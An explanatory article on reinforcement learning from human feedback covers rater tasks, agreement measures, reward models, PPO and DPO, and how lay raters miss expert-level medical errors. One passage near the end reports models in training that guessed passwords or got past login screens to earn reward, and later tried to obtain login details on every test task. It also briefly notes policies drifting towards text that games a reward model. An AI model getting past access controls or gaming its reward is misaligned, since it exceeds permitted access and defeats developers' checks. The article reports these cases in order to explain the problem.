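# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the detection of expert-level errors

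## What are people asked to do when they rate a language model's answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The program writes a sentence by choosing one of these pieces, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their answers this way.

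Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next piece of text. The model picks up grammar and many facts this way, but it may respond to a question by adding more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, attributes such behaviour to the training objective, because predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Supervised fine-tuning narrows this gap by training the model on examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers,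 and trained the model further on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers.

A written example gives the model one answer to imitate, but no measure of how good its own answers are. For some tasks a program can supply that measure, by checking a sum or running code. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a collection of more than 40,000 rated pairs of answers from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that human feedback still matters for answers that nobody can easily verify, such as an engaging story. Much everyday medical and legal advice can't be checked by a program either, so developers ask people to judge it. A rater is a person whose judgement of a model's answers is used in training or evaluation. The judgements are used to train a second program, the reward model, which scores new answers, and those scores then guide the language model's training.

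### The task

A rater for InstructGPT saw a prompt and one answer, scored the answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. After scoring all the answers to a prompt, the rater ranked them, four to nine in total, and could declare ties.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, raters saw two answers to the same prompt. They scored each on five-point scales for correctness and completeness, coherence, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. Then they chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could use a search engine to check facts but could not copy in text from a chatbot. A judgement about which of two answers to a prompt is better is called a preference comparison, and these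 comparisons are the usual training data for RLHF.

Studies differ in what they let an undecided rater do. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could choose "about the same" in the middle of their scale. *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns conversations between AI agents and users, instructs raters to pick a side even when the two items are hard to separate, and then to enter a confidence of zero. The confidence rating is useful because without it, a guess would look the same in the data as an informed choice.

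The written instructions also set out which qualities raters should prioritise. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prefer answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and in most tasks to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. A much more helpful answer could still beat a slightly more truthful one, unless the prompt came from a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. But when the same contractors were labelling the training data, their instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness, so the model was trained and evaluated under different priorities.

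Wang and colleagues excluded risky subjects by instructing raters to flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Unqualified raters therefore don't have to assess answers they cannot judge well, but a reward model trained on this data has to apply what it learned from other topics to medicine.

Raters may also have a time limit. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report on the contractors who rate Google's Gemini models. One contractor was first given 30 minutes for each task, but some months later had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate roughly 500 words per answer, sometimes more.

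### Judging the whole answer or marking its faults

A preference comparison records only which answer the rater preferred, and the reason could be its accuracy, tone or layout. Raters can also be asked to mark the passages they object to and give a reason. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters did both. They highlighted passages they liked and disliked in two long answers, ticked reasons from a list that included "states something that's factually wrong", and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone, which suggests that most of the work is reading the answers.

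The raters agreed much less on what to mark than on which answer was better. On 100 items that all four raters judged, agreement on the better answer reached a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues do not read this as conflict, because the raters were not asked to mark every fault and might well have endorsed a colleague's mark on seeing it. This complicates error detection, because an unmarked passage may be sound or may contain a fault that the rater did not mark.

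People also agree less about some kinds of fault than others. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three people marked errors in texts that language models had written from tables of data. Agreement on the number of errors per system was high for plainly incorrect facts (0.81, where 1 is again perfect) and close to zero or negative for statements they labelled misleading.

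The two formats can be combined. Raters in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) first score each answer on its own for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the answers. They also have reference notes on the screen so they don't have to rely on intuition.

### A mistake that does not show

On the telemedicine site HealthTap, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) print two replies to this question in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, a study of how lay readers judge medical answers. A physician wrote that it would not. The condition usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is to insert a tube between the ribs to draw out the air around the lung so that it can expand again. Lung reduction is an elective operation, unsuited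 to an acute problem. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, generated the other reply, which was only that the surgery might improve the condition, without a guarantee.

Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin. Emphysema without the adjective is a chronic lung disease, and lung reduction surgery, which removes damaged lung tissue, is a treatment for some people with the disease. The shared word makes it easy to mistake the surgery for a treatment for subcutaneous emphysema.

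The model's answer is misleading when compared with the physician's reply, but nothing in its wording shows this. It is grammatical, addresses the question, contradicts neither itself nor the prompt, and sounds responsibly cautious. The physician's text is rougher, with an abbreviation ("Subcut.") and a lot of detail. A rater with no medical training who had to score both for clarity could easily favour the model. Wang and colleagues also tell raters who consider two answers tied to lean towards the shorter one, which here is the model's, at 16 words against 66. Their raters would have skipped this question as medical advice, but in a project that kept such questions, the rule would lead raters who couldn't tell which answer was better to favour the misleading one.

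Here, an expert-level error is a mistake that a reader cannot see from the text alone and that takes professional knowledge or careful checking to find. A wrong sum in a list of visible figures does not count, even if many people overlook it. A rater may miss an expert-level error for several reasons, and the definition does not specify which.

A lay rater, meaning someone without professional training in the subject of the answer, may lack the knowledge to judge it, and may never have heard of subcutaneous emphysema, for example. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of how researchers measure agreement, James (2026) notes that domain experts, who have such training, are often essential in fields such as law because they resolve ambiguities that others misread. Projects do not always match raters to topics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI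 answers*, Google reportedly told GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors evaluate AI answers, not to let them skip prompts outside their expertise.

Lack of time is a separate cause, though the first often obscures it. With a search engine and ten minutes, the same lay rater could probably find out that the condition is air under the skin and begin to doubt the operation, but a rater on a deadline does not do that search. James cites evidence that tight deadlines push annotators towards superficial judgements and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons, since people who use the same rule of thumb give the same answer.

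Raters may also lose attention. A chest surgeon at the end of a long session may read "lung reduction" and "emphysema" and move on. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. When ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small, and some of the inconsistency must reflect taste, since participants were choosing the answer they would rather receive. Still, a single vote from one person is an unreliable measurement. Attention checks and repeat questions can identify careless raters, but not careful raters who lack the necessary medical knowledge.

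### Measuring detection and agreement

Suppose two raters, A and B, each check the same 100 answers and either flag an answer as wrong or accept it. Twenty of the answers contain one mistake each. All the counts are invented.

| | Answer contains a mistake | Answer is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag it | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Only A flags it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only B flags it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
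| Neither flags it | 11 | 74 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Rater A flags 12 answers, and 8 of them contain a mistake. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of wrong answers that the rater flags, here 8/20, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 8/12, or 67%. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as correct, here 12/20, or 60%.

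In this example the detection rate and the false approval rate add up to 100% only because each wrong answer has one mistake. If an answer had three errors and a rater rejected it for one of them, the rater would have missed two errors without falsely approving the answer. Some papers call the false approval rate the "false positive rate", counting approval as the positive result. Elsewhere that term means the share of correct answers that a rater wrongly flags, which for A is 4/80, or 5%.

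Accuracy alone is a poor guide here. Rater A judges 84 out of 100 answers correctly, but a rater who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 80 correctly.

All these figures require someone to know which answers are wrong. Training projects often lack that knowledge, so they report how far raters agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters. A and B give the same verdict on 94 answers, but since both accept most of what they see, they would often coincide by luck. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict:

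$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_e = 0.12 \times 0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.88 \approx 0.79$, and kappa is about 0.72. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be used with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing.

Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score most when the thing to find is rare. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models acting as annotators agreed on 97% of more than 62,000 texts, but kappa was only 0.60 because the feature they were looking for appeared in about 5% of cases. Expert-level errors may well be rare too.

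Reported agreement on preference comparisons varies widely with how researchers treat the data. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. This is close to what CH-Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But they collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart, so the 0.89 describes only the ratings that remained. If four lay raters favour the model's reply on lung surgery and a fifth, a nurse, strongly favours the physician's, this procedure discards the nurse's rating.

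Raters can agree closely and still be wrong in the same way. A and B reach a kappa conventionally labelled "substantial", yet both miss 11 of the 20 mistakes. James points out that agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently (reliability), but not that they measure what they should (validity).

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examines a real case in which crowdworkers agreed with each other but not with experts. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored the same 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, but the two panels' average scores correlated at 0.07 or less on every scale. The correlation was lowest, at 0.006, for consistency, which measures whether a summary's facts match the article. The crowd's scores depended partly on which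 article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it, so they were of little use for telling good systems from bad.

The comparison is limited because the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of rating and the crowdworkers did not. Narayanan claims only that the panels are not interchangeable and does not show that the experts were right. But both panels were reliable by the usual statistics, and either would have appeared so if it had been the only one used.

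## How are ratings turned into a reward for training?

The steps after rating are the same whether a developer hires crowdworkers or experts. Once the developer has used the reward model's scores to train the language model, raters can compare its new answers and the developer can repeat the process.

Developers need a reward model because training takes far more judgements than people can give. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They used about 60,000 human judgements, but the training algorithm needed a score for each of two million answers. The reward model supplied those scores, nearly all for answers that no rater saw.

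### Fitting the reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers usually build it from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took a model they had fine-tuned on written examples, removed the final layer, which produces the word probabilities, and trained the rest to output one score instead. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the language model had learned about grammar and facts.

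Raters mostly supply choices rather than scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. So the training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

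The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Here that number is the reward gap, $r(A) - r(B)$. A gap of 0 corresponds to a predicted even split between raters, a gap of 1 to 73% preferring A, and a gap of 3 to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

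Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 70 prefer A. The odds are 7 to 3, so the reward gap that predicts this split is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

The training algorithm does not solve this equation for one pair at a time. It adjusts the reward model's internal numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the raters' choices:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

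Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ the answer the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all the comparisons. For the pair above, the average loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 at a gap of 0.85, where the reward model's prediction matches the split in votes. It climbs to 0.95 at a gap of 3, because a reward model that is nearly certain of A gives a very low probability to the 30 votes for B.

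Real datasets rarely contain 100 votes on the same pair. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer the same item in only 5% of cases, to measure agreement. With a single vote for A, the loss on that pair would keep falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grew. But the same network also scores thousands of other pairs, and in some of them a rater rejected an answer much like A. Those votes limit the gap, so a prediction of 70% reflects a pattern across many similar pairs.

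The network can also overfit, meaning that it memorises its training pairs and becomes worse at predicting new ones. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings of four to nine answers, which produce between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Because these pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

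#### Scores have no natural zero

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

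Whether a score is positive or negative therefore doesn't show whether the answer is correct. If two answers to a medical question are both wrong, the one that raters like better still gets the higher score, and a plain comparison doesn't record that both were wrong.

#### Allowing for slips

Raters sometimes press the wrong button or stop paying attention. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which changes the prediction to $0.9\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B)) + 0.05$. The predicted share for A never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. In the example, the best gap grows from 0.85 to 0.96, because random answers now account for some of the 30 votes for B.

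This correction works for mistakes that favor either answer equally often. The formula cannot distinguish a mistake that most raters share from a real preference.

Christiano and colleagues also let raters judge two items equally good or say that they could not compare them. An "equally good" verdict counted as half a vote for each item. The researchers left out pairs that a rater could not compare, so those pairs had no influence on the reward.

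#### Testing the predictions

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters they were not trained on. They split their raters into five groups, trained on the choices of four groups, and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the held-out group, against 72.4% for raters in the training groups. Since the raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a reward model predicts a rater's choice almost as well as another rater's choice would. These results don't show how often the preferred answer was correct, because the researchers measured accuracy against the raters' choices.

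### Training the language model on the scores

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training changes these probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The simplest goal would be the highest possible average score. But the reward model is only a reliable guide to answers that resemble the ones raters compared, and a policy that trains on the score alone can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a program that detects positive product reviews as the reward, and had a model continue passages from books. They note that without a restraint, the policy would end up writing incoherent text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for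 moving away from the policy's starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The averages are over answers that the policy writes. The starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the policy gives some answer eight times as often as it did at the start, the penalty for that answer is $\beta \ln 8$, or about 1.04 when β is 0.5.

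*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

#### The exact solution

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

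The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The term $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, rewrite the objective for a single prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

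The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the right-hand side is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

For two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves a simple rule for the odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Take the pair on which 70 of 100 raters preferred A, with a reward gap of $\ln(7/3)$, and suppose that the starting policy gave both answers equally often. With β = 0.5, the odds become $(7/3)^2$, or about 5.4 to 1 in favour of A. The result depends heavily on β:

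| β | Odds of A over B after training | Share of A among the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 to 1 | more than 99.9% |

When β is 1, the policy gives each answer as often as the raters preferred it. With a smaller β, it almost always gives the answer that 70% of them preferred and almost never gives B, which the other 30 people preferred. The formula contains no information about who those 30 people were or why they preferred B.

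The result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy gave B ten times as often as A, then with β = 0.5 the trained model would still give B more often, with odds of A to B of only 0.54 to 1.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Nobody can apply the exact solution directly, because $Z(x)$ requires a score for every possible answer. The model that Ziegler and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 pieces of text. Even for their 24-piece continuations, that makes roughly $10^{113}$ possibilities. Developers instead let the policy write a sample of answers, score those, and adjust the probabilities a little at a time. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for reinforcement learning in general and tested on simulated robots and video games. Applied to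 a language model, one round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts (512 at a time in the summarisation work by Ziegler and colleagues).
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect at each point in the answer. The difference between the outcome and this estimate is the advantage.
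4. The algorithm raises the probability of word pieces with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It passes over the same batch several times, then collects new answers.

Reusing a batch saves effort but can push the policy too far on the evidence of a few hundred answers. PPO limits this. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a word piece under the updated policy divided by its probability when the batch was written, and let $\hat{A}$ be its advantage. The algorithm maximises the average of

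$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose a word piece had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but going beyond 12% brings no further gain. With a negative advantage, the gain stops at 8%. The minimum in the formula matters when an update has gone the wrong way and made a bad word piece more likely. The limit then doesn't apply, so the objective keeps getting worse and the algorithm has a reason to reverse the change.

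Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε set to 0.2, and −0.39 without any limit, which is worse than acting at random.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves within a round, but small moves can add up across rounds. The KL penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the starting model. Researchers still adjust these details. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the PPO objective and explores replacing the clip.

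PPO works with very coarse information about mistakes. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored only complete summaries. With such a reward, a wrong dose in an otherwise sound medical answer affects training only if it lowers the score of the whole answer. The value function helps spread credit across the text, but it estimates the same overall score.

Training for higher scores can also damage other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model got worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They reduced the damage by mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates, and raters liked the model's answers about as much as before.

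### Repeating with fresh comparisons

As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones raters compared, so the reward model has to score kinds of text it has no data about. New comparisons can correct this. To test how much they help, Ziegler and colleagues trained some policies with a fixed reward model and others with one that they retrained 19 times during training, using new judgements of the policy's latest answers.

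Raters preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, and the policy trained with the fixed reward model often wrote inaccurate summaries. Fresh comparisons made no clear difference on a simpler task, continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The researchers suggest that style takes very little data to learn.

Later projects repeated the cycle less often. Stiennon and colleagues sent raters large batches of comparisons and retrained on all the data collected so far, partly to control data quality more closely. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT involved answers from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, though some involved answers from models already trained with PPO. A new round of comparisons lets raters reject faults that the last round of training introduced, if they notice them.

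### Direct preference optimisation

PPO keeps four networks in play: the policy, a copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the value function. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the same comparisons with only the policy and the copy. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), begins with the exact solution and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

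$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term that nobody can compute, $Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it drops out of the reward gap:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but this gap. Put the gap into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, and group the probabilities by model. The result is

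$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big\{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big\}\Big)\Big]$$

A computer can calculate every term from the probabilities that the two language models assign to the two answers. In the running example, with equal starting probabilities and β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when half the logarithm of the odds equals $\ln(7/3)$. The odds are then $(7/3)^2$, or about 5.4 to 1, matching the earlier result.

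Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, by an amount that depends on how far the policy's ranking is from the rater's. Rafailov and colleagues treat $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the policy's implicit reward for an answer, and weight each pair by $\sigma$ of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the preferred answer's. At the start both rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if the preferred answer's reward is 2 points higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 points lower. The pairs on which the policy's ranking differs most from the rater's therefore have the most influence, including any on which the rater was wrong. A simpler version without the weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

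In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), DPO performed as well as or better than PPO at controlling the tone of a text, summarising, and replying to single messages. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

DPO is simpler, but in its basic form it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and does not sample new answers, so it has no equivalent of a reward model scoring millions of answers that no one has read. For expert-level errors, the choice of algorithm matters less than one might expect, because PPO and DPO can start from the same choices and use the same formula to interpret them.

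### A short history of the method

Researchers had studied learning from human preferences for years before Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to modern neural networks in 2017. Contractors without special expertise watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in a formula. Many of the tasks had a true score that the researchers hid from the learning algorithm and used afterwards to check whether the raters' choices had led to real success, a check that isn't possible for everyday medical advice.

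In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For story continuations in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the trained model to the original 86% of the time. The models trained to summarise mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet raters preferred their summaries even to ones written by people. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, which would have rewarded the models for copying. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with the hired raters only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time.

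Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by training and supervising their raters much more closely, and the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. The researchers noted that made-up facts in summaries are fairly easy to spot, but expected mistakes to become "more subtle and safety-critical" as AI systems took on more important work.

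InstructGPT extended the method in 2022 from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Raters preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where an answer should use only information given in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater can catch these errors by comparing the answer with the prompt, so this improvement is weak evidence about expert-level errors. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, which shows that the gains extended beyond errors that can be caught by checking the prompt. But an attentive lay person can look up many of those misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues write that the method fits the model to the preferences of a specific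 group, mostly their raters and researchers.

### What supplies the reward in current models

Human preferences are now one source of reward among several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs crowdworkers do to help improve its models. It also describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, using ordinary computer programs, and tasks concerning the model's conduct. The grader in such training may be another language model or a fixed program.

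OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. It mentions improvements to the grading during this stage, but its short description of the training does not name the sources of reward. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called Astra the first of its models to be trained with significant supervision from other models. That supervision could include scoring answers, but it might also mean monitoring the process. These statements show that developers use several kinds of grader, but not how much of the reward still comes from people.

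#### Rewards that a program can check

A fixed program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a piece of code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends basing rewards on such checks wherever a task allows them. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, with little computation, and developers can read its code to see what they are rewarding. A learned reward model is an approximation, and a policy can learn to produce answers that score well because of the model's errors. The guide still recommends learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly can't check.

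Developers can combine the two. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares several ways of training one model on both mathematics problems and open-ended chat. In one, a program checked the mathematics and a reward model scored the chat. In another, the reward model scored everything, which kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in chat. So a learned reward can work even where a program could do the checking. The comparison doesn't show how well a learned reward works in medicine, where researchers can't count the correct answers as easily afterwards.

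Checkable rewards can also go wrong, because a program checks only what its designers thought to check. Some of Anthropic's training tasks gave the model a login screen but no password, and attempts that guessed common passwords or found another way past the screen earned higher rewards. In a later test with new login screens, every production model Anthropic tested tried to obtain login details on every task. An audit found that about half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded such cheating or left room for it. Anthropic removed those tasks from future training until it could improve them.

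#### Why medical and legal advice is harder to check

Programs are good at checking mathematics and code because the correct result often has a form they can recognise. If a solution several pages long ends in a number, a program can compare that number with the right one. Clinical and legal advice seldom ends in a result that a program can check this way.

A program could check the reply to the patient with air under the skin who asked about lung reduction surgery by searching for the phrase "chest tube". But it would reject a correct answer that described the tube in other words, and accept one that mentioned a chest tube only to advise against it. The right advice may also depend on facts the patient left out, in which case a good answer would ask for them. Some medical questions, such as multiple-choice exam questions, have checkable answers, but a model that answers them correctly can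 still write a misleading reply to a patient.

Law has the same difficulty. A program with access to a database can check whether a cited case exists. Deciding whether the case supports the argument, and whether it applies in the client's jurisdiction, takes legal judgement. In both fields, someone also has to supply the correct answer before a program can check against it, which usually means paying a professional.

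For much of this advice, the reward has to come from someone's judgement, whether raters give it directly, experts write it down as criteria, or another model stands in for them. When the judgements are preference comparisons, each training example consists of a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the one they rejected. The loss has no term for whether either answer was true. Ziegler and colleagues call testing the finished model with the same raters "perilous", because it can show that the model fits the raters' judgements but not that those judgements capture what matters.

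The reward model may still contain relevant knowledge, because it starts out as a language model whose pretraining text may well have included the fact that lung reduction surgery does not treat air under the skin. Whether this fact affects the score depends on the raters. If they tend to choose medically correct answers, training will raise the scores of such answers, perhaps even for questions that no rater has judged. If they tend to choose short and fluent answers, training will raise the scores of those instead, and the medical fact may make no difference. The starting policy might favour the correct answer anyway, but the reward pushes it towards correct answers only to the extent that raters' choices favoured them.

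## Who supplies the ratings?

Developers collect ratings from their own users, freelancers, the staff of outsourcing firms and, increasingly, doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Research papers from 2021 and 2022 describe these raters most fully. At that time, a project might have a few dozen raters, who could talk to the researchers in a shared chat room. Much of the evidence for later years comes from journalists and the contractors who spoke to them, often anonymously.

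### Contractors in the early papers

OpenAI found its contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often candidates agreed with them on which text was sensitive (toxic, sexual or political, for example) and how to rank answers, with a pass mark of roughly 75%. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. None of these steps was designed to test professional knowledge. The ranking test could expose candidates who overlooked mistakes, but only mistakes the researchers had noticed themselves.

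Nineteen of the about 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey. The highest qualification was an undergraduate degree for ten of them, a master's for seven, and high school for two. None had a doctorate. The published results do not include the subjects of the degrees. The respondents could have included a physician, because 22% were Bangladeshi and doctors in Bangladesh qualify with a bachelor's degree, but the selection process was not designed to find one.

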